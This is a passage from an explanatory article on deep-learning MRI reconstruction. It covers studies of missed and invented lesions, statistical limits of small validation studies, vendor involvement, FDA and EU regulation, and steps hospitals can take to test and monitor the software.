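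An older spine study, *Deep learning-accelerated image reconstruction in back pain-MRI imaging* (Estler, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), did count findings. Its 60 patients each had a standard scan and an accelerated one that took about 60% less time. All 34 relevant disc herniations and all five fractures were visible on both scans. However, the comparison started from lesions on the standard scan, so it could not reveal a false finding on the fast one. Herniated discs are also large compared with the details that are at risk according to the theory.

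### Brain metastases and residual tumour

Brain metastases are a harder test because many are only a few millimetres across. *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases* (Asari, Yasaka and colleagues, 2025) covers 47 patients, 21 of whom had a total of 117 metastases, more than half of them smaller than 5 mm. Two reviewers established the diagnoses using earlier and later scans, other sequences and medical records. Three other readers then looked for metastases in images from two Canon programs, one that removes noise and a newer one that also increases resolution. Both programs worked from the same raw data, so movement between scans could not affect the comparison.

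| Reader | Metastases found, newer program | Metastases found, older program | False alarms per patient, newer | False alarms per patient, older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 (79%) | 95 (81%) | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 107 (91%) | 102 (87%) | 0.89 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 81 (69%) | 76 (65%) | 0.23 | 0.47 |

The newer program had a significantly better overall detection score (0.842 compared with 0.797), which combines correct detections, false alarms and the readers' confidence. None of the differences in sensitivity was significant, and results varied far more between readers than between programs. This is good evidence that the added sharpening did not create many false metastases. But since both programs use trained networks, the study cannot show whether either loses metastases that would be visible in a conventional reconstruction.

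Haller and colleagues describe a study that compared accelerated with standard scans in 33 patients with 94 metastases. Readers missed five metastases on the accelerated images, and lesions under 4 mm that took up little contrast agent were the most likely to be missed. Unusually, the scan protocol reduced resolution somewhat without saving time, so trained reconstruction may not be the only cause of the misses.

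The review also includes images of small probable metastases that were visible on a standard scan, invisible on a later scan accelerated with a commercial product, and visible again on the next standard scan. Because the lesions reappeared, successful treatment is unlikely to explain why they were missing from the accelerated scan. A radiologist who had seen only the first two scans might have concluded that the patient was improving.

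After brain surgery, doctors need to know whether any tumour remains. In *Multidisciplinary, Clinical Assessment of Accelerated Deep-Learning MRI Protocols*, Ruff, Hauser and colleagues (2025) gave 33 patients both a conventional and a fast scan within 48 hours of an operation. The fast scans used Deep Resolve Boost at 4× acceleration and took 42% less time on a 1.5-tesla scanner and 29% less at 3 tesla. A neuroradiologist, a neurosurgeon, a neuro-oncologist and a radiation oncologist read the images in separate sessions at least two weeks apart. At 3 tesla they reported similar amounts of residual tumour on both scans. At 1.5 tesla they reported more on the fast scans, and the neurosurgeon accounted for much of the difference, with four cases.

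The extra findings could be real tumour that the conventional scan did not show, or false alarms that could lead to unnecessary treatment. The study compared the two scans only with each other, so it cannot establish which. The scans also differed in more than their reconstruction. At 1.5 tesla, the conventional T1-weighted images came from a different type of sequence, and the fast scan always came second, which gave the contrast agent more time to reach the tissue.

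Ruff and colleagues also confirm that Deep Resolve Boost is an unrolled network. It was trained on more than 25,000 slices from volunteers, presumably few of whom had tumours. The network therefore learned about unmeasured detail mostly from people without the diseases that radiologists look for.

### Why readers prefer smooth images

All four specialists strongly preferred the fast images taken after brain surgery. For FLAIR, a sequence that suppresses the signal from fluid, they chose the fast images 91% of the time at 1.5 tesla and 97% at 3 tesla. Such preferences are hard to interpret because readers like images with little noise and sharp edges, and software can produce both without more information from the patient.

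In the Deep Resolve study at one hospital, the fast scans used a higher acceleration factor than the conventional scans (3.58 on average, compared with 1.54) and fewer repeated measurements, both of which make the raw data noisier. Readers still rated the fast images as less noisy. The improvement therefore came from the processing, which may have removed faint detail along with the noise.

Sharpness can mislead in the same way. In *Quantification of edge-enhancing effects using accelerated deep learning reconstructed orbital MRI sequences* (2026), two readers generally found edges in eye-socket images sharper with trained reconstruction. One reader also rated the appearance of the tissue inside those edges better, but the other often rated it worse. Their confidence in detecting lesions did not change.

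Blinding only partly solves the problem, since a radiologist who has worked with denoised images may recognise them. All the readers in the study by Lyo and colleagues had seen denoised images before. A preference score helps show whether radiologists will accept the images, but sensitivity and false alarms have to be measured separately.

### New artefacts in 84.8% of sequences

*Deep Resolve Boost in 2D MRI for Neuroradiology* (Hakim, Rohner and colleagues, American Journal of Neuroradiology, 2026) compared Deep Resolve Boost with standard brain scans. According to the results that Iagaru and colleagues quote, image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, and equal to or better than the standard scan in 95.7% of sequences. The most striking figure against these products is that 84.8% of the accelerated sequences had new artefacts, often in the brainstem and deep grey matter. Existing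 artefacts were more pronounced in 27.3% of sequences, and the hippocampus, brainstem and cerebellum were less clearly delineated.

If the percentages for quality and new artefacts refer to the same sequences, at least 80.5% of them had a new artefact but were still rated as good as the standard scan or better. In that case, a rating of overall quality is almost useless for detecting new artefacts.

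Iagaru and colleagues cite these results as evidence that hallucinations in MRI are not rare. The 84.8% figure does not establish that, because it includes all new artefacts, without separating invented structure from ordinary artefacts such as streaks. It is only an upper limit on the share of sequences with invented structure, which could be a few per cent or most of the 84.8%.

Some of the artefacts resembled disease. In coronal FLAIR images of two patients, the fast scan had less noise and slightly better overall quality, but it showed abnormal areas in the temporal lobes that could pass for lesions. Other sequences from the same examinations, including high-resolution 3D images, confirmed that there were no lesions there. These artefacts are hallucinations by the definition used for other reconstructions, whatever physical effect triggered them.

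Many other artefacts are easier to recognise. Estler and colleagues describe banding, a pattern of streaks along the phase-encoding direction, in which the scanner skips lines of k-space. Banding typically appears where the signal is weak in learned reconstructions of line-by-line scans. The streaks are straight and regular, unlike anatomy, though they can cover a faint lesion. Estler and colleagues saw no increase in artefacts in their own 60 patients.

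Scan settings can also cause problems. At a congress, Velling, Brix and colleagues (2025) reported that Deep Resolve Boost could reduce the signal when the number of repeated measurements was not smaller than the acceleration factor. They also found that artefacts disappeared if the scanner covered a much wider area in the phase-encoding direction, which requires more data.

A change in the acquisition can create the appearance of a tumour even when the network contributes nothing to it. Haller and colleagues show a fast scan of a lower spine in which an uneven signal inside the spinal canal resembles a growth. A standard scan a few days later was normal. They suggest that the shorter sequence changed how moving spinal fluid appeared, or left the fluid too little time to recover its signal.

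To separate these causes, researchers could reconstruct the same fast data with a conventional method, as in the stress tests. Two readers could then count how many of the new artefacts look artificial and, more importantly for a hospital, how many they would have reported as disease.

*Deep Learning Reconstruction of Accelerated MRI* reports specific false findings in a hip scan from the university hospital in Bern. Deep Resolve Boost had shortened the acquisition by only a third, from 3:03 to 2:03 minutes. The fast image showed cartilage separating from the bone and a diffuse cartilage defect, while the conventional image showed an intact joint. The case report assumes the conventional image was correct, but the fast scan had higher resolution, so an examination inside the joint would have been stronger proof.

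Haller and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are probably rare at accelerations of 2× to 4×, and that nobody has reported them with commercial products and recommended protocols. The hip and temporal-lobe cases make the second claim doubtful, unless the protocols used in those cases departed from the recommendations. Hallucinations may still be rare at these accelerations, but confirming that requires counting how often they occur.

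### What a small study can rule out

Suppose that a fast scan hides a certain lesion in a fraction p of the patients who have it. The probability that a study of n such patients contains no hidden lesion is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result is the one for which this probability is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a study of 26 patients finds no lesions hidden by the fast scan, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of hidden lesions is 10.9%. If the fast scan hid one lesion in nine, about one in 20 studies of this size would still find no hidden lesions. For a large number of patients n, the limit is close to 3/n.

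| Patients with the lesion, none missed | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 26 | 11% |
| 34 | 8.4% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

The table counts only patients who have the lesion. The 26 patients in the study by Lyo and colleagues had many different conditions, so the upper limit on the miss rate for any single kind of lesion is much higher than 11%. The back-pain results rule out a miss rate above 8.4% for disc herniations, but for fractures they rule out only rates above 45%.

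Counting lesions or sequences instead of patients gives larger numbers, but lesions in the same patient are not independent evidence because they share the same scan, movement and contrast agent. In the study by Asari and colleagues, one patient had 24 of the 117 metastases.

If 5% of scanned patients have a given lesion, researchers would need to scan about 6,000 patients to find 299 with it. They can reduce this number by recruiting people who already have a diagnosis, but their lesions are often larger and easier to see than those a hospital finds for the first time.

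Invented lesions are easier to study because every patient without the lesion can contribute. If 300 healthy knees show no false tear, the rate of false tears is probably below 1%. This test does not require patients with a rare disease, so vendors seem to have little reason not to provide it.

### Larger studies and the role of vendors

Several recent studies have more patients, but most still measure image quality. *Deep Learning HASTE for Upper Abdominal MRI* is a prospective study of 166 patients who had a conventional scan of the upper abdomen and then a fast one. Three readers preferred the fast images and saw fewer artefacts in them. They also scored "diagnostic performance" from 1 to 5, but this score measures their opinion of the images, not how often their diagnoses were correct.

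*Optimizing high-resolution knee MRI at 3 tesla* (Deppe, Lerchbaumer and colleagues, 2026) compared conventional scans of 75 patients with scans of 75 different patients that used trained reconstruction. The hospital used the acceleration mainly to double the resolution within each slice, and total scan time fell only from 10:14 to 9:30 minutes. Readers rated the new images about half a point higher on a five-point scale. Deppe and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test diagnostic accuracy and call for randomised studies that do.

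The largest comparison in the review by Haller and colleagues measured scan time and the time patients spent in the room across 7,346 examinations on 10 scanners. A product that works on finished images cut scan time by up to 53% and room time by up to 41%. A product that works on k-space data cut scan time by up to 27% and hardly changed room time.

Quality ratings also do not cover automatic measurements. In patients with multiple sclerosis, one accelerated scan gave a brain volume 0.9% lower and a thalamus volume 4% higher than the standard scan. Healthy adults lose about 1% of their brain volume per year, so a hospital that switched to the accelerated scan between a patient's two visits could mistake the effect of the switch for a year of shrinkage.

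Companies are closely involved in this research. *Deep Learning Enables 60% Accelerated Volumetric Brain MRI While Preserving Quantitative Performance* (Bash, Wang and colleagues), a multicentre trial of faster brain scans, had nine authors, five of whom worked for Subtle Medical, which sells image-enhancement software. *Examining the Effect of Deep Learning-Based Image Reconstruction* (Sim, Yap and colleagues, 2025), a shoulder study with 49 participants, lists AIRS Medical among its affiliations, and the 2026 knee study lists Siemens Healthineers. The review of 93 studies relied on lists supplied by vendors, and one of its seven authors runs an AI company while another holds stock or options in Subtle Medical.

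Such ties are a concern mainly because they can influence what gets measured and published. They do not make the measurements wrong, and the company's engineers often know best how to set up the scan. But a vendor has good reason to pay for a study of scan time and image quality, where its product is likely to do well, and little reason to pay for a search through hundreds of small lesions for the few that disappeared. Hospitals could require that search before buying the software, with someone other than the vendor choosing the cases, the margin and the readers.

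## Regulatory clearance, acceptance at the hospital and monitoring in use

In the United States, a vendor can usually sell reconstruction software without showing how many small lesions it obscures or falsely adds. The FDA mainly compares the software with an earlier product, so a hospital has to check for itself whether the images are good enough for a particular diagnosis.

### Clearance by comparison with an earlier device

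The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and most imaging devices fall into the middle one, class II. To sell a class II device, a company normally files a premarket notification, or 510(k), which must show that the device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues (2026) describe this process for imaging devices in *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*. They are FDA staff, but their article does not represent FDA policy.

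The evidence has to support the indications for use, the official statement of what the device is for. For MRI reconstruction, these are very broad. GE's AIR Recon DL is indicated for all anatomies and patients of all ages, and Innolitics gives similar wording for Sonic DL. For such broad indications, companies typically submit laboratory tests, overall judgements of image quality and sample clinical images, but no results for specific diagnoses. Delfino and colleagues explain that a clinical study of every possible use would be too burdensome, and that the FDA tries to ask all makers of a product type for similar evidence.

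A company can submit evidence for a specific task, such as detecting one kind of lesion, and the indications then include that task. If the indications don't include a task, a buyer should not assume that anyone has tested the software for it.

### What GE and AIRS Medical submitted

The FDA (2025) cleared a new version of AIR Recon DL in December 2025. This version adds networks for scans that combine several intermediate images, such as diffusion scans, which measure how freely water moves in tissue. The FDA (2026) cleared a new version of SwiftMR, AIRS Medical's add-on for finished images, in March 2026. The public summaries describe the following evidence.

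| | AIR Recon DL | SwiftMR |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | Earlier AIR Recon DL | Earlier SwiftMR |
| Phantom tests | Noise, sharpness, low-contrast detectability, phase accuracy | None reported |
| Synthetic objects added to patient data | Raw data from 4 brain scans | None reported |
| Repeated scans | 6 volunteers, each sequence 4 times | None reported |
| Patient images | 34 datasets | Number not given |
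| Readers | 1 radiologist | None reported |
| Test for invented detail | None reported | None reported |

GE's test with synthetic objects is the most relevant to missing lesions. GE added small objects to the raw data before reconstruction and chose sizes and intensities that made them hard to detect. The objects had almost the same contrast as with the earlier version and a higher contrast-to-noise ratio.

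Contrast matters more than the contrast-to-noise ratio, because a denoiser can raise the ratio while making a lesion fainter. Suppose a lesion is 10 units brighter than its surroundings and the noise is 5 units, which gives a ratio of 2. If the software halves the contrast to 5 and cuts the noise to 1.25, the ratio doubles to 4. GE's result for contrast is reassuring, but it comes from four scans of one organ. Measuring known objects also doesn't reveal false ones elsewhere in the image.

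The comparison also exposed an error in the predicate, an earlier version that was already on sale. In the brain's ventricles, the measured diffusion should stay the same at every scan setting, but with the predicate it fell as the diffusion weighting increased. A new product that matched this predicate would have had the same error, so equivalence to a predicate does not show that a product is accurate.

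SwiftMR had to raise the signal-to-noise ratio by at least 40% at its lowest denoising level, and by one additional percentage point at each higher level. It also had to reduce the width of a selected edge by between 0.13% and 4.5%, depending on the setting. At least 90% of the dataset had to meet each criterion. Software that gave every tissue a uniform shade and sharp borders could pass both tests while erasing every faint lesion inside a tissue.

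An earlier submission for AIR Recon DL included a larger reader study. According to Innolitics, three radiologists compared AIR Recon DL with conventional reconstruction in 133 cases from 10 sites. Lesions were at least as easy to see with AIR Recon DL in 123 of the 124 cases with disease, which is useful evidence against widespread loss of visible lesions. False lesions would be easiest to count in cases without disease, but the study had only nine of these, and Innolitics lists no count of false lesions.

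The companies may have given the FDA more information than the public summaries contain. A hospital can ask them for the results of any tests for invented detail, such as the sFRC method that FDA researchers developed.

### Guidance on AI software and planned changes

In January 2025, the FDA (2025) announced draft guidance on what companies should submit for AI-enabled devices and how to manage the devices over their lifetime. The agency put the final version on the lower-priority B-list in its plan for fiscal 2026. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when Taylor (2026) reported that finishing it had become a top priority for fiscal 2027. Even final FDA guidance does not bind companies.

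The FDA's guidance on planned changes is final. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time, while developers may want to keep retraining a network. A predetermined change control plan lets them do so within limits. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will develop and test them, and their expected benefits and risks. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission for each one. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the August 2025 guidance also sets out when a change still needs a new submission. Under such a plan, a hospital's cleared network can change while its name stays the same.

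The FDA may eventually issue separate guidance for diffusion-based reconstruction. In August 2026, it asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after sale (FDA, 2026). Its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper and does not set requirements.

### European rules in late 2026

In the European Union, reconstruction software must meet the Medical Devices Regulation of 2017. MRI scanners are normally in class IIa, and software that drives a scanner or influences its use takes the same class. Stand-alone software whose images inform a diagnosis is in class IIa or higher. The company must prepare a clinical evaluation and monitor safety after sale, and a notified body (an independent organisation designated by a national authority) must assess conformity. Makers of class IIa imaging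 software, unlike makers of implants, do not have to publish a summary of their clinical evidence, so a European hospital has to ask the vendor for the kind of evidence that the FDA publishes.

The AI Act adds requirements for high-risk AI systems, covering training data, accuracy, robustness, logging and human oversight. A system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and a notified body must assess the device. The law firm Taylor Wessing considers it settled that AI-enabled medical devices fall under these rules.

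The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products do not apply yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for these requirements as 2 August 2028, a year later than in the original Act. Products already on the market by then have a grace period, which ends if their makers change the design significantly. Some of today's reconstruction software may therefore stay in use for years without having to meet the requirements.

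The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also narrows the meaning of "safety component". It excludes AI whose only functions are ones such as performance optimisation or service efficiency, and AI does not qualify merely by being part of a regulated product. A scanner maker might therefore argue that its built-in reconstruction is not a safety component because it only makes scanning faster. This argument would not help the maker of a stand-alone program that is itself a medical device. The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit AI Act requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection.

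One provision already requires organisations that use AI, including hospitals, to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. In a radiology department, this could include training readers to recognise reconstruction errors.

The EU's device rules may change too. The European Commission proposed a revision in December 2025, and RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the proposal. In November 2026, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* reported that Parliament would vote in December. The 2017 regulation stays in force until Parliament and the Council agree on a new text.

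### Fixing the settings

A hospital's acceptance procedure should start with the settings, because later test results apply only to the settings tested. The physicist and radiologists set a maximum acceleration and a fixed denoising strength for each protocol, and technologists should not change them from patient to patient. SwiftMR has nine denoising levels and six sharpness levels, which give 54 combinations at each acceleration. Lyo and colleagues had fewer choices with Deep Resolve, which let users change only the acceleration factor and the number of repeated measurements.

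Delfino and colleagues illustrate why acceleration needs a limit. They added a simulated lesion to a fastMRI brain image and reconstructed it conventionally and with a U-Net. Both reconstructions showed the lesion at 4× and lost it at 8×. The network did not cause the loss, but its 8× image looked good enough for diagnosis, while the conventional one was obviously poor. The U-Net's 8× image also had a lower error than the conventional 4× image, which showed the lesion. A hospital that chose its acceleration by appearance or average error could therefore choose one that loses such a lesion.

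The right limit also varies between protocols. On Lyo and colleagues' scale, where 3 means no preference, fast axial T2 brain scans scored 3.89 and fast sagittal scans of the thoracic spine with fat suppression scored 3.12. These scores are a reason to test protocols separately, but each comes from only a handful of scan pairs, too few to guide the choice of settings. Velling and colleagues, at a hospital in Oulu, Finland, also see a need to identify the limits within which Deep Resolve Boost works well. They found signal loss with certain combinations of settings, which supports fixing the combinations used in advance.

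### Scanning phantoms with faint objects

The second step is to scan a phantom, an object whose contents the physicist knows exactly. It should contain small, low-contrast objects, because large bright ones stay visible in almost any reconstruction. The physicist scans it with the conventional protocol and at each permitted acceleration, then counts the visible objects and measures their contrast. The same scans also test for invented detail, because any structure that appears in the image of a uniform part of the phantom is false.

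Repeating a scan in the same position varies only the noise. Moving and rotating the phantom between scans changes how the objects line up with the pixels and with the direction in which the scanner skips lines. The physicist should also use the hospital's own coils, since their sensitivities affect what the scanner can measure.

GE's use of phantoms in its submission shows that such tests are practical, but passing them does not establish that patients are safe. A plastic disc does not resemble a brain, so a network may preserve the disc and still replace a small cyst with normal anatomy, which appeared thousands of times in its training data.

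GE's synthetic objects offer a closer match to patients. Because the forward operator is linear, adding a lesion x_det to the patient's image changes the raw data from y to

y + Ax_det

The physicist calculates Ax_det, the raw data that an artificial lesion x_det would produce, adds it to the data from a real scan, and runs the reconstruction. This places a lesion of known contrast in real anatomy. The hospital needs access to the raw data, and the scanner software must accept the altered file.

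### Scanning patients both ways

Next, the hospital scans volunteers or patients with both the conventional and the fast protocol. Volunteers are useful for finding artefacts and false lesions, but patients are needed to check whether the fast protocol still shows real lesions.

A hospital can fit this kind of comparison into its normal schedule. Lyo and colleagues began theirs as an internal quality project and included patients whenever the scanner had time for both versions. They finished scanning in about three weeks, but such a small sample can reveal only common problems.

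Radiologists should record what they find as well as which images they prefer. The best evidence for this comes from a CT study by Jensen and colleagues, described by Delfino and colleagues, in which three readers looked for liver metastases. The readers gave low-dose images with learned reconstruction a higher average quality score than standard-dose images (3.6 compared with 3.4 out of 5), but detected only 136 of 161 lesions on them, compared with 159 on the standard-dose images.

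Jensen and colleagues changed the dose and the reconstruction together, so their study cannot establish which change caused the losses. A hospital buying fast MRI will similarly combine the reconstruction software with less data. It needs to know whether the complete protocol loses lesions, whichever part is responsible.

### Keeping a conventional sequence

In a hybrid protocol, at least one sequence of the examination stays conventional. If a fast sequence shows something unexpected, the radiologist can look for it in the conventional one without calling the patient back. This reduces the time saved. With the average times Lyo and colleagues measured, five conventional sequences take 554 seconds and five fast ones take 269. Four fast and one conventional take 326 seconds, so the saving falls from 52% to 41%.

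The evidence for this step comes from individual cases, not trials. In two patients, for example, other sequences ruled out apparent lesions in the temporal lobes. The cross-check works only if the lesion would be visible in the conventional sequence, so the hospital should choose that sequence for the disease that concerns it most. The T1-weighted sequence is another candidate for brain examinations, because readers found grey and white matter harder to tell apart on some fast versions of it.

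A conventional sequence is more useful for investigating a suspicious finding than for discovering a lesion that the fast scan has erased. Radiologists will find an erased lesion only if they read the conventional images as carefully as the fast ones.

### Labels, raw data and updates

Every processed image should carry a label, visible to the radiologist, that gives the product, software version, acceleration, and denoising and sharpening levels. Delfino and colleagues argue that readers need to know when a network has processed an image, because they may otherwise trust its appearance without allowing for its limits. Their 8× example supports this reasoning, but a reader study would be needed to show that labels reduce readers' mistakes.

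The hospital should keep raw data where it can, so that an investigator can reconstruct a disputed scan conventionally or test its data consistency. The storage needed is manageable. With 20 coils, 320 samples per line, 80 lines and 8 bytes per sample, one slice takes about 4 MB. Five sequences of 30 slices take about 0.6 GB per patient, so a scanner with 20 patients a day produces about 1.1 TB in 90 days. Three-dimensional and dynamic scans need more. A hospital that cannot keep everything could store data for a few months and save disputed cases permanently. For add-on software such as SwiftMR, it should also keep the unenhanced image.

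The last step is to repeat the tests after every software update. US law requires companies to review and document all design changes, but the FDA does not review each one before release, even if the company has no change control plan. Stored raw data make retesting easier because the physicist can reconstruct the same scans with the old and new versions and subtract the images. Since the data are identical, any difference comes from the software. The test set should include scans with faint lesions, scans with motion and scans of the phantom. A radiologist still has to judge whether any differences matter.

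### Why incident databases contain few hallucinations

The FDA publishes adverse event reports in its MAUDE database. Manufacturers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have contributed to. Manufacturers must also report malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. Doctors and patients can report other problems. The reports are often incomplete, and the database does not contain the number of scans, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it.

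A hallucination reaches such a database only if another test contradicts the scan, someone suspects the reconstruction, and someone files a report. The reconstruction may escape suspicion because a missed lesion looks like a radiologist's oversight, and a lesion that appears on the next scan looks like new disease. Delfino and colleagues add that artefacts from a network are hard to identify because they can reflect both the patient and the training data. Even when the error is recognised, a hospital may not have to report it if it corrects the error before the patient comes to serious harm.

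Suppose that 1,000 scans contain an important false or missing detail, another test contradicts 5% of them, staff examine the reconstruction in a tenth of those, and they report half of the errors they find. Staff would then file two or three reports. An absence of reports is therefore very weak evidence that hallucinations are rare.

Counting diagnoses before and after a hospital introduces the software is not sensitive enough either. Suppose radiologists find a meniscal tear in 30% of 1,000 knees beforehand. Software that hid one tear in ten would lower that figure by three percentage points, but chance alone could easily move it up or down by four in the next 1,000 knees.

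The radiology department can compare reports from fast scans with findings from surgery, tissue samples and later scans, and reconstruct the stored data conventionally whenever they disagree. It can also give a few patients both a fast and a conventional scan every month to check whether performance has changed since acceptance. Staff should report suspected hallucinations to the vendor even if nobody was harmed, and include the software version, settings and raw data.

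### When a second program processes the image

Monitoring becomes harder if a second vendor's software enhances images that the scanner's own network has already processed. AuntMinnie reports an example from AIRS Medical in which adding SwiftMR to AIR Recon DL cut a brain scan from 15 to 9 minutes. More than 1,700 sites use SwiftMR, though not all of them combine it with another network. *Beyond the AI Upgrade* (Jalkiewicz, 2026), a sponsored article, describes a rural hospital that runs Subtle Medical's SubtleHD on images from Siemens's Deep Resolve. A radiologist there finds the images less noisy and clearer after contrast injection, but the article gives no lesion counts.

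Two programs run in sequence can erase a lesion that either would preserve alone. In wavelet denoising with a soft threshold of 0.5, a coefficient of 0.7 becomes 0.2, which leaves a faint trace of the lesion, and a second pass reduces it to zero. Trained networks are more complicated, but they can also remove contrast in stages. The second program can also sharpen a weak false edge introduced by the first.

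The second program usually works on finished images, so it cannot check its output against the k-space data. The noise in those images is also unusual, because the first network has already removed much of it. This is a distribution shift unless the developers trained the second program on such images.

The SwiftMR submission contains some evidence on images already processed by scanner makers' networks, which made up 18.8% of the validation data. AIRS Medical states that prior processing does not harm anatomical fidelity, but the public summary does not describe how the company tested this. The pass criteria for noise and sharpness allowed 10% of the whole dataset to fail. If all the failures were among the already processed images, more than half of those images could have failed without changing the result.

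A hospital that combines two programs should test them as one product, at the settings it will use, and repeat the tests when either vendor releases an update. It should also archive the image that passes from one program to the other. If a suspicious detail appears in the final image, an investigator can compare this intermediate image with a conventional reconstruction of the same raw data and find the stage at which it first appeared.
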